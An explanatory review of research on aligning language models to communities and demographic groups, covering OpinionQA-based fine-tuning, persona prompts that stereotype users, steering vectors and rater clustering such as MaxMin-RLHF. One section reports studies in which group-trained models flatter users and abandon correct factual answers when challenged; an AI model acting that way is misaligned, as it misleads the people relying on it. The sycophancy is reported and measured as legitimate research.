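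Fine-tuning on a community's votes works better than describing the community in a prompt. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell highly upvoted comments from the rest, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, scored 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small model fine-tuned separately for each subreddit averaged 0.74. Without examples or extra guidance, prompted models missed over 80% of the highly upvoted comments.

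But one model trained on all 15 subreddits together scored 0.73. Each separate model had far less training data, so the comparison may understate the benefit of specializing. Even so, these communities seem to reward many of the same things, and a developer who built 15 models instead of one would have gained very little.

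## Models fine-tuned to thirteen American demographic groups

Pollsters group people by traits such as party, sex and income, rather than by communities they chose to join, such as subreddits. Researchers who want to align models to American demographic groups often take their categories and data from OpinionQA, a test that Santurkar and colleagues published in 2023. It combines fifteen polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021.

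### What OpinionQA measured

To compare a model with a group, Santurkar and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer option. They then calculated how far those probabilities would have to move along the scale to match the group's answers:

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and neighboring options are one step apart. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

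By this measure, all 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. All nine models represented some groups poorly, including widowed people, Mormons and people aged 65 or over.

Santurkar and colleagues tried to steer the models toward 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Prompting helped little, even though they counted only the best of three prompt wordings for each question.

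An earlier finding about OpenAI's text-davinci-003 is relevant to later attempts to train a model for each group. The model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. On contentious topics, its answers were close to the most common answers among liberals and moderates, but not to the full range of their answers. Santurkar and colleagues wrote that the kind of training it received pushes a model toward "caricatures" of these groups. They warned that anyone who checked only the most common answers would wrongly conclude that the model represented Democrats very well. They also asked developers not to treat OpinionQA as a benchmark to optimize indiscriminately.

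### One poll question becomes training data

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used the most common answers in OpinionQA to train models. It adapted four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 groups in three ways: prompting, supervised fine-tuning on preferred replies, and DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This produced 156 versions.

One of the poll questions asks whether there is too much or too little emphasis on encouraging girls. A language model rewrote each question as a message someone might send to a chatbot, without revealing the answer options. It then wrote replies arguing for each option, with instructions not to hedge. A model checked the replies, and the researchers discarded any that refused to answer or stayed neutral. For each group, they labeled the replies arguing for the group's most common answer as preferred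 and the rest as rejected.

Suppose 40% of a group answered "too little", 35% "about right" and 25% "too much". All 30 of the group's preference pairs for this question would favor "too little", and the views of the other 60% would appear only as rejected responses. Suppose a second group split 38%, 42% and 20%. Training would push its model toward "about right" and away from "too little", even though the two groups' answers overlap by 93%.

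Using only the modal answer also removes the point at which training should stop. If the pairs reflected how many people held each view, 40 would favor "too little" over "about right" for every 35 that favored the reverse. With the researchers' setting of β = 0.1, DPO's loss would then be lowest when training had multiplied the odds of "too little" against "about right" by (40/35)¹⁰, or about 3.8. When every pair favors "too little", the loss keeps falling as the rejected answer becomes less likely, so only the length and settings of the training limit the change.

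Zhao and colleagues trained only on questions where the groups being compared did not all have the same most common answer. Of the 1,065 questions available for training, 939 met this condition for Democrats and Republicans, and 450 for men and women. These numbers are surprisingly high. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, also compared the parties' most common answers in OpinionQA, but kept only 200 questions on which they differed. The two teams must have selected questions or calculated the most common answers differently. If the larger numbers came from an error in calculating those answers, some of the models learned views that their groups did not favor.

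### Who the thirteen groups leave out

The 13 groups come from five traits: party, gender, education, income and marital status. Zhao and colleagues needed groups large enough to have a stable modal answer, so they merged some categories and dropped others.

The Democratic and Republican groups each include independents who lean toward that party, but there is no model for independents who lean toward neither. The two gender groups are male and female, and the researchers dropped anyone who gave neither answer. OpinionQA's question asks about the sex people were assigned at birth, so a transgender woman who answered "male" helped define the male model.

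Education went from six categories to three, which put people who never finished high school with high school graduates. Income went from five to three, with a "middle" group of $30,000 to $75,000. Marital status went from six to three, which put widowed and divorced people together as "previously married". OpinionQA had singled out widowed people as poorly represented, but they still have no model of their own. Neither do Mormons or people over 65, because none of the models is for a religion or an age group.

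A married Republican woman with a degree and a low income belongs to five of the groups, so she would have five models to choose from, and they could give her conflicting answers.

### How often a model gave its own group's answer

The clearest test of the training uses new questions on which two groups' most common answers differed. The table shows how often a model chose its own group's most common answer, the other group's, or neither, averaged over the four base models and five traits.

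| Method | Own group's answer | Other group's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 29.1% | 41.8% |
| Prompt naming the group | 30.2% | 28.2% | 41.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% | 31.4% |

DPO taught the models something specific to their groups, because a general shift toward popular answers would have raised both of the first two columns. But most of the gain came from replacing answers that neither group favored, and the models chose the other group's answer almost as often as before. The gap between how often the models chose their own group's answer and the other group's was widest for political parties, at 26.8 percentage points, and narrowest for marital status, at 7.2.

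The prompt was a weak baseline because it stated which group the user belonged to but included no instruction to answer as a member of that group. The researchers scored all the models by the probability they assigned to replies that another model had written, so the test doesn't show whether the models would express these opinions in replies they wrote themselves.

Training helped some groups more than others. This table shows each group's average across the four models on all the test questions, including those on which the groups agreed.

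| Group | Modal answer chosen before DPO | After DPO | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republican | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
| Male | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |
| Female | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| High school or less | 39.1% | 45.5% | 6.4 |
| Some college | 41.2% | 48.4% | 7.2 |
| College graduate | 40.1% | 47.8% | 7.7 |
| Low income | 40.5% | 49.4% | 8.9 |
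| Middle income | 40.6% | 47.4% | 6.8 |
| High income | 39.8% | 46.2% | 6.4 |
| Married or partnered | 40.0% | 44.9% | 4.9 |
| Previously married | 40.0% | 46.4% | 6.4 |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% | 8.8 |

Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained nearly twice as much, so the gap between them doubled. The two parties' gains differed by more than the choice of test questions could explain. The same was true of men and women, and of married and never-married people, but not of any education or income groups. Zhao and colleagues point out that unequal gains are not necessarily unfair, since members of some groups may disagree more with each other, and some groups may have started further from the model's answers.

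Except for the Democratic models, the trained models still missed their group's most common answer more than half the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards disagreement within groups.

A model can also match a group on each question and still misrepresent how the group's opinions fit together. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared OpinionGPT, a set of models fine-tuned on Reddit posts by different demographic groups, with prompts describing the same ten groups. On 193 questions from the World Values Survey, fine-tuning came closer to the groups' answers on individual questions. The researchers also checked whether answers to different questions were correlated across the groups as they are in the human data. Prompting did slightly better on this test, but neither method came close to the human pattern. Because these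 correlations are based on group averages, they do not show whether either method can reproduce the mix of opinions that one person holds.

### Changes in flattery and factual accuracy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Training on one group's opinions might increase it, because the model learns to give the answers a particular audience prefers. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured sycophancy before and after training, with prompts that named no group.

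In one factual test, the user hinted at a right or wrong answer to a general-knowledge question. In another, the user responded to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Other prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how warmly it affirmed the poster (validation), how fully it accepted the poster's account (framing) and how much it hedged (indirectness).

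The effects of DPO differed by group on three of the seven measures. One was validation, where the target group accounted for 44% of the variation in how much it changed, compared with 18% when the researchers shuffled the group labels. The other two measured how well the models kept their answers when challenged.

The clearest contrast was between the parties. After DPO, validation averaged 2.93 in the Democratic models and 2.66 in the Republican ones. When challenged, the Democratic models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one on about 10% of the factual questions, compared with about 13% for the Republican models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 18.5% and 25.3%. A Republican who used the Republican model could therefore get a less reliable answer to a question unrelated to politics.

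A single sycophancy score would hide many of these changes, because increases on some measures cancel out decreases on others. Across the 156 versions, the individual measures changed in either direction by an average of twice as much as the combined score. Nine of the 52 DPO versions barely changed on the combined score, even though at least one measure shifted by more than one standard deviation.

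The researchers found a ratio of two, but independent random changes in the seven measures would produce a higher ratio of √7, or about 2.6, so this cancellation is not itself evidence of a pattern. The comparison with shuffled labels and the similar results for several base models are better evidence that the changes depended on the group.

The measures also probably do not all capture sycophancy. In one post, a father had stopped his 14-year-old daughter from joining an astronomy club. The Democratic version of Llama called him a "concerned and involved parent" but questioned his reasoning, and it scored 3 for validation. The Republican version told him he was in the right, yet scored only 1. Zhao and colleagues found that the most similar question in the training data was the one about encouraging girls. Democrats' modal answer was "too little emphasis", and Republicans' was "about right".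 The difference between the two responses may reflect opinions learned from the training data rather than a difference in sycophancy.

All 52 versions trained with supervised fine-tuning became less indirect, by more than a point on the five-point scale. The preferred replies for every group argued for one side without hedging, so the models probably picked up this style from the replies rather than from any group's views.

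### Would random groups give the same results?

Zhao and colleagues caution that they have shown an association between groups and changes in behavior, but not what caused it. The groups' training sets may have differed in how much members disagreed, how narrowly the most common answer led, or how far that answer was from the model's original one. Any of these differences could produce different changes even if the demographic label had no effect. The researchers also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

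They suggest, but did not run, a control that would divide the survey respondents into random pseudo-groups and train a model for each in the same way. Random groups would differ in their opinions only by chance. If their models diverged as much as the Democratic and Republican ones, the cause would be training on one-sided answers, not anything distinctive about the parties. The comparison would need careful design, because large random groups would have different most common answers only on questions where the leading options were nearly tied. Those questions would be atypical and might be too few to train on.

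### Who rates the answers and how developers train on them

Ali and colleagues trained models on people's ratings of chatbot answers, so they didn't have to turn poll questions into conversations. They reported the gaps between groups of raters as percentage differences in odds, which sound larger than the gaps are. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, so if 40% of women called an answer toxic, about 35% of men would. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than White participants', so if half of White participants found an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would. Whether participants lived in Germany or the United States made no statistically significant difference on any of the five rating scales.

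How the ratings were collected and used had larger effects than whether the raters were men or women. The table shows the average toxicity of the trained models' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Choice | Toxicity was lower with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Women's ratings | 0.035 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | Five-point scale | 0.044 |
| All ratings or the majority verdict | All ratings | 0.084 |
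| DPO or GRPO | DPO | 0.139 |

The third comparison is not entirely fair, because keeping every rating (about three per answer) gave the model more training data than keeping one verdict per answer. But averaging the ratings also left one verdict per answer and worked nearly as well as keeping them all. The majority verdict may do worse partly because it leaves out how far the other raters disagreed.

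The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings than liberal and White participants, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that generous raters approve more of the weaker answers, which leaves less contrast between good and bad answers for the model to learn from. Another is that GPT-4o-mini, which graded the trained models, may rate emotional awareness more as White and liberal raters do. In that case, a lower score would not mean that a model served Black or conservative users badly. To find out, researchers would have to ask members of each group which model they preferred.

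The training method also affects how a model combines two groups' opinions. Liu and colleagues trained models on 11 mixtures of two groups' majority answers, from 0% to 100% of one group's views. On questions covered in training, the models favored the larger side by more than its share of the data. The effect appeared with all five sequences of training methods but was weaker when GRPO came last. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers followed the mixture more closely.

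This supports the complaint that pooled training serves minorities poorly, but it also suggests remedies that do not require separate models. Liu and colleagues gave models that already favored one party a second round of supervised fine-tuning on evenly mixed answers, after which the models sided with each party about equally often. DPO on the same mixture left most of the original preference in place, and strongly partisan models returned to balance only when most of the new training examples came from the other party.

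## Demographic profiles in the prompt

Training a separate model for each demographic group takes data and computing power. Keeping one model and putting a demographic profile of the user in its prompt takes less of both. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a profile brings a model's answers closer to the individual user or only to the user's group.

### Seven models answer for 1,000 people

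Zhong and colleagues selected 1,000 respondents and 55 questions from the World Values Survey, with five questions from each of 11 topics. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, the model received no information about the user. In the second, it received a profile with traits such as age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it received a conversation in which the user asked a chatbot for career or investment advice and mentioned some of these traits.

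The researchers measured accuracy by correlating the model's 55 answers with each respondent's and averaging the correlations over all respondents. A score of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The dialogue column below averages the two kinds of advice.

| Model | Accuracy with no information | With a profile | With a dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
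| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. GPT-5.1, the most advanced of them, improved only from 0.584 to 0.613. The two models that had been least accurate without any information improved the most.

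The correlations partly reflect the questions' different answer scales. Some questions use a 1 to 4 scale and others a 1 to 10 scale, and the researchers treated the answers as plain numbers, apparently without rescaling them. If half the questions used each scale, two people answering at random would still correlate at about 0.32, because both would tend to give higher numbers on the longer scales. This helps explain how a model can score almost 0.6 with no information about the user.

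### The homogenization rate

To find out whether the gains came from modeling individuals, Zhong and colleagues calculated a centroid for each demographic group, made up of the group's median answer to each question. The homogenization rate is the share of users for whom

distance(model's answers, centroid) < distance(user's own answers, centroid)

The researchers measured straight-line distance across all 55 questions and averaged the rate over six ways of grouping people, including by age, education and continent. For comparison, they replaced the model's answers with those of another person from the same group. That person's answers were closer to the centroid about 50% of the time, a rate they call the human baseline.

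With a demographic profile in the prompt, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group centroid than the user's own answers for 80.8% of users. The rate was 83.2% for Qwen2.5 72B and 79.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Only Llama 3.1 8B fell below the baseline, at 28%. With a dialogue, the rate dropped for every model, to 32.4% for GPT-5.1.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve accuracy by replacing individuals with a group prototype, a process they call "alignment by stereotyping". They support this with a permutation test, shuffling the group labels 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. For five models, the real labels gave a significantly higher rate than shuffled ones under all six groupings. This shows that these models' answers depended on the user's group, but any model that made good use of a profile would also pass the test.

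### The best guess from limited information

A high homogenization rate can also come from a shortage of information. Suppose a model knows only which group a person belongs to, and the group's answers to a question have mean μ and variance σ². If the model predicts p for everyone in the group, its expected squared error is

σ² + (p − μ)²

The model can't reduce σ², because nothing in the profile distinguishes one member from another. It can only make the second term zero, by predicting the group's average. If the aim were to minimize absolute error, the best prediction would be the group's median, which is Zhong and colleagues' definition of the centroid.

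Suppose five people's answers on a ten-point scale have a mean and median of 5. A model predicts 5 for all of them.

| Person | Own answer | Distance from the centroid | Is the prediction closer to the centroid? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | Yes | 9 |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Chloe | 5 | 0 | No (tie) | 0 |
| David | 6 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Elif | 8 | 3 | Yes | 9 |

The homogenization rate is 80%, about the same as GPT-5.1's, and the average squared error is 4. No other prediction based only on group membership has a lower expected error.

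Now suppose the model assigns the five real answers to the group's members at random. The spread of answers matches the group's exactly, and the homogenization rate falls to 50% if ties count as half. But the average squared error doubles to 8, because Ana may get Elif's answer. The human baseline also substitutes one group member's answers for another's, so it measures the same thing as this shuffle. A model that matched the baseline could therefore predict individuals less accurately than one that homogenized nearly everybody.

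The rate can also stay high when a model has a good deal of information about the individual. If it could explain half of the variance within a group, its best predictions would typically lie only about 71% as far from the centroid as people's real answers do, so most users would still count as homogenized. This may explain why adding short statements about a respondent's values, drawn from their own survey answers, raised GPT-5.1's rate from 81.4% to 93.3%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the statements acted as further demographic clues, but they report no accuracy figure for this test, so the statements may equally have improved the predictions.

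A perfect model would have a rate of zero, because its answers would be exactly as far from the centroid as the user's. But wild guesses can also produce a low rate. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate with a profile and also the lowest accuracy.

### How little a profile reveals

Earlier research had found that profiles contain little information about individual judgments. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity or politeness. The raters' traits explained at most 10.6% of the variance in the ratings, and only 0.5% in one dataset. By contrast, traits that included political attitudes as well as demographics explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. On survey questions where traits explained more of the variance, giving them to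 models also improved the models' predictions more. For toxicity ratings in one dataset, telling GPT-4 about the rater slightly reduced its accuracy.

In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested whether a person's profile still helps a model predict their other answers once it has seen some of their opinions. They gave eleven open models eight of a respondent's answers to a US survey and asked for the probability of each possible answer to another question. Adding the respondent's own 15-trait profile reduced the median model's error by 3% in a survey about economic inequality and by 1% in one about national identity. A randomly chosen person's profile did not help. GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra gained about twice as much from the correct profile as the median open model.

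Profiles can therefore help individuals, but only slightly. A regression fitted to other people's real answers gained slightly less from the same profiles than the median model did. This suggests that the benefit is small mainly because of the profiles, not because the models fail to use them.

### Why dialogue reduced homogenization

Zhong and colleagues suggest that a conversation preserves more of a user's individuality than a compact profile does. But GPT-5 wrote the user's side of these conversations from the demographic profile, so any individuality the conversations added was mostly fictional. For a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia, for example, it could make up a personality but had no information about the real respondent's views on God or immigration.

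The accuracy scores are consistent with this. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B all did worse with a dialogue than with no information. GPT-5.1 was also less accurate after conversations about careers than after those about investments (0.539 versus 0.574), even though its homogenization rate was lower (20.7% versus 44.1%). Its answers moved away from the group's centroid without moving closer to the user.

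The size of the drop also depends on the measure. Averaged over all users, GPT-5.1's answers after a dialogue were still closer to the centroids than people's own answers were. If only 32.4% of users were pulled closer, they must have moved much further than the rest.

The dialogue and the profile differed in more than format. The dialogue could name the user's country, while the profile gave only the continent. The model was instructed to adopt the user's perspective in the dialogue condition, but to tailor its answer to the user's situation in the profile condition. The effect of conversation length varied by model. In career conversations, GPT-5.1's rate was 85% after one turn, 81% after three and 24% after five, whereas Qwen2.5 72B's rate hardly changed between one turn and five.

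The researchers repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from PRISM. Three of the four models they tested gave answers further from the group centroids after reading a conversation than after reading a profile. This is a better test because real conversations do contain evidence about the individual, but it measured only distance from the centroid, not whether the answers were closer to what those users believed.

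### Errors that scarce information does not explain

Some of Zhong and colleagues' findings hold regardless of how one interprets the homogenization rate. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 0.599 to 0.550 when it received a profile, while its homogenization rate was 69.4%, compared with roughly 50% for models with no information. A model making the best use of a profile would not do worse than it did without one. The evidence that Qwen2.5 7B was stereotyping particular groups is weaker, since its homogenization rate was significantly higher than with shuffled labels under only three of the six groupings.

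Five models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Zhong and colleagues measured this by dividing the distance between two groups' centroids in the model's answers by the same distance in people's answers. A model that knew little about individuals but gave everyone their group's median answer would score exactly 1. QwQ 32B scored 1.77, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3 scored about 1.4, and Llama 3.1 70B scored only 1.03. A lack of information about individuals doesn't explain these scores, which reflect mistaken pictures of the groups. GPT-5.1 scored 0.95, so it showed no exaggeration on this measure.

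In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested more directly whether models make the best guess available. They used half the respondents to build a lookup table of the most common answer among real people with each set of traits, and the other half to test it. They then gave the same traits to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models.

On ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the table was right 59% of the time and the best models did about as well. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, the table was right 39% of the time, while the models were right 17% to 25% of the time when they gave a single answer. Many of those questions have ten-point scales, where an answer that is off by one point counts as wrong. The gap was much smaller when measured by distance. Sonnet's answers were off by an average of 1.84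 points and the table's by 1.74. Still, a model that had learned the groups' real answers should at least have matched the table.

Chen and colleagues also compared how much of the variance in people's answers and in the models' answers was between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in a model's answers. Having a model give a single answer per person inflates this share, because even the lookup table would show 100% if it gave everyone in a group the same answer. But the share was also too high when the models gave a probability for each option, which lets them express disagreement within a group. For Sonnet, the median excess was about 10 percentage points in both surveys.

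#### Models can exaggerate and shrink group differences

Wang, Shan and Ku found the opposite problem, that even with the correct profile, the median model's group differences were only about a fifth as large as the real ones. White respondents were 20 percentage points more likely than Black respondents not to want the federal government to prioritize reducing economic inequality, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Models also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models showed atheists as more likely to say so.

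The models reproduced 76% of the group differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in attitudes. The regression, which used the same information, reproduced 92% of the differences in circumstances and 77% of those in attitudes. A lack of information in the prompt therefore doesn't explain the models' poor results on attitudes.

The way researchers collect answers explains part of the conflict with Chen and colleagues' results. Suppose 60% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, and a model estimates 52% and 49%, shrinking a 15-point difference to 3 points. If researchers record only the model's most probable answer for each group, everyone in the first group appears to support the policy and nobody in the second does, a difference of 100 points. Wang, Shan and Ku used the models' probabilities. They also counted only differences of at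 least 5 points among real people, so they would have missed divisions that a model invented.

The Pew Research Center built "digital twins" by giving each model a real panelist's profile and earlier answers, then asked for one new answer at a time. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate group differences and make some opinions look nearly universal. Pew's main report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

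### When the prompt includes the person's own views

Stereotyping is easier to identify when the prompt contains evidence about the individual and the model still answers according to the group. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested this by asking models to write statements for a person with a given demographic trait and opinion. Some pairings were common among Pew's respondents, while others were less common, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending.

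The prompt stated the person's opinion, so the models did not have to guess it. But across personas based on politics, race and gender, the share of statements that expressed that opinion was 9.7 percentage points lower for less common pairings of group and opinion. For political personas, it fell from 92.5% to 75.9%. Sometimes the models instead wrote statements supporting the view they associated with the group.

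Many people differ from their group in this way. In Pew data, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. The seven models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

Wang, Shan and Ku found a related problem in newer models by swapping people's profiles while keeping their earlier answers. People with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the median model's predictions, the difference was 51 points when people were grouped by the income shown in the prompt, but 2 points when they were grouped by their real incomes.

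Relying on the stated income is reasonable if the other answers reveal little about wealth, and the regression also relied on it. But the regression extracted more information from people's earlier answers. After the swap, its predictions still reproduced 27% of the group differences in the inequality survey when grouped by respondents' real traits, compared with 12% for the median model.

### Portraits that resemble an outsider's

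A model can also misrepresent a group when it isn't predicting any particular person. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares four models with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Members of each group answered open questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers instructed the models to speak from the perspective of someone with that identity.

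The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. For the question about what it is like to have the identity in American society, the four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one example, GPT-4's answer about immigration as a person with impaired vision focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

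Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this to the training text. Writers seldom state their own identity, so a passage containing the words "blind person" may well have been written by someone who can see. Prompts that used names common among Black Americans instead of the words "Black man" or "Black woman" often produced answers closer to those of Black participants, which supports this explanation. The explanation doesn't cover models trained on text or ratings linked to the identity of the people who supplied them.

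The models' answers were also less varied than people's for every question and on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the researchers' five response categories. The best-guess argument does not justify this lack of variety, because the task was to represent a varied group and a model could have answered differently each time. Raising the temperature helped little. At the highest setting, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, but its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

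In toxicity ratings and similar tasks, the researchers did not find that models resembled outsiders more than group members. All four models date from 2023, so the exact counts may not apply to current models.

### Steering through internal activations

Researchers can also change a model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text, instead of describing a person in the prompt. They take the difference between the activations produced by two contrasting instructions, such as to answer as a man or as a woman. Adding some of that difference while the model answers a new question pushes the answer toward one of the two roles. Researchers can adjust the strength of this push, whereas a prompt either includes a trait or leaves it out.

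*Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) uses "demographic vectors" to simulate public opinion. For each trait, such as income, GPT-4o wrote 40 survey questions likely to bring out related attitudes and biases. For each value of the trait, such as low income, it also wrote five instructions to play someone with that value. The vectors are based on how a model behaves when it plays a member of the group, not on the answers of real members. If the model's portrayal is a stereotype, strengthening the vector will probably exaggerate it.

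The source of the persona matters for prompts as well. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) built personas from records of people's public behavior and used them to simulate the survey answers of demographic groups. When the records came from a different domain than the survey, the personas rarely worked better than basic demographic traits, largely because they described a different population. Assigning personas accurately to the simulated groups improved results substantially. Personas based on people's answers to the same survey became more useful for new questions as they included more earlier answers.

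## Groups computed from people's ratings

Age, education and religion reveal little about what an individual wants, so a developer can instead compute groups from people's choices. The data are usually ratings, such as which of two chatbot answers a person preferred or whether they considered a post toxic. Most grouping algorithms return as many groups as the developer specifies, whether or not people form distinct groups.

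### K-means

K-means is one of the simplest of these algorithms, and Polis, an online tool for public consultations, uses it to form opinion groups. It treats each person's answers as a point in space:

1. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centroids, often at random.
2. Each person joins the nearest centroid.
3. Each centroid moves to the average position of the people who joined it.
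4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until nobody changes group.

Suppose five people have scores of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, and two centroids start at 1 and 2. The person with a score of 1 joins the first centroid and everyone else joins the second, which moves to their average, 5. The person who scored 2 is now closer to the first centroid and switches. The centroids move to 1.5 and 6, nobody else switches, and the algorithm stops.

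The squared distances from people to their centroids now add up to 14.5. Grouping 1, 2, 4 and 5 together and leaving 9 alone would lower the total to 10, but the algorithm can't reach that division from where it stopped. Analysts therefore run k-means from many starting points and keep the division with the smallest total.

### Expectation-maximization

K-means needs comparable ratings from everyone, but two people rating chatbot answers may never have judged the same pair. Expectation-maximization (EM) avoids this problem by comparing each rater with a model of each group, not with other raters. It starts with a rough reward model for every group and alternates between two steps.

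The expectation step calculates L_ik, the probability that someone with group k's reward model would have made all of rater i's choices. The probability that rater i belongs to group k is then L_ik times the group's size, divided by the sum of that product over all groups, as with the latent classes of Europeans.

The maximization step refits each group's reward model to the raters' choices, weighting each rater by the probability that they belong to that group. A simpler "hard" version assigns each rater entirely to the group whose model best fits their choices.

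In a small example, four raters each choose five times between a concise answer and a detailed one, and they pick the concise answer 5, 4, 2 and 1 times. Model A starts with a 60% chance of picking the concise answer and model B with a 50% chance. Hard EM puts each rater in the group whose model gives their choices the higher probability. For the rater with four concise picks, that probability is 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.052 under A and 0.5⁵ = 0.031 under B, so this rater joins group A. The rater with five concise picks also joins A, and the other two join B. Refitting each model to its group gives A a 90% chance of picking the concise answer (9 of 10 choices) and B a 30% chance (3 of 10). Nobody switches groups in the next round, so the loop ends. A single model fitted to all four raters would put the chance at 60%, which is at least 20 percentage points from each rater's actual rate.

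But hard EM can also produce two groups from people who are all the same. Suppose every rater in a large population has a 60% chance of picking the concise answer. By luck, some will pick it more often than others in five tries. From the same starting point, the algorithm separates those with at least three concise picks from the rest, and ends with one group that apparently picks the concise answer 72% of the time and another that picks it 34% of the time. With enough data, the version with probabilities is safer, because its best fit is two identical groups.

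### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used hard EM to sort raters and fit a reward model to each group. They then trained one language model for everybody, so the groups influence the training but users don't get separate models. At each step, the method finds the group whose expected reward is currently lowest and adjusts the language model to raise it. The aim is to find the model π that maximizes

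min over groups u of (average reward r_u for π's answers) − β × (distance of π from the starting model)

The table compares this with averaging, using invented scores. Group 1 makes up 80% of raters and likes cheerful answers, while group 2 makes up 20% and likes short ones.

| Answer | Group 1's score | Group 2's score | Weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and long | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 1 |
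| Cheerful and short | 8 | 7 | 7.8 | 7 |
| Neutral and very short | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 2 |

Averaging the ratings selects the long cheerful answer, which group 2 dislikes. Training for the worst-off group selects the short cheerful answer, which lowers group 1's rating by two points and raises group 2's by six.

This works only if the two groups' scores are on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so subtracting 8 from all of group 1's scores would describe the same preferences. The lowest scores would then be 1, 0 and −6, and the method would select the long cheerful answer. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as equally well off, because the raters' choices don't determine it.

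In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play raters with two different sets of preferences. EM assigned every simulated rater to the correct group after four rounds. The researchers also trained a single reward model on the two groups' pooled choices, varying the ratio between the groups.

| Ratio of larger to smaller group | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
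|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Pooling left the smaller group with a reward model about as accurate as guessing, which would give 50%, even when that group made up a third of the raters. In tests on three pairs of groups, the MaxMin models beat the original language model 54.5% to 60% of the time by each group's standards. Models trained on pooled 10:1 data beat it only 45% to 46% of the time by the smaller group's standards. GPT-4 judged the responses to only 50 test prompts, so the individual win rates are imprecise.

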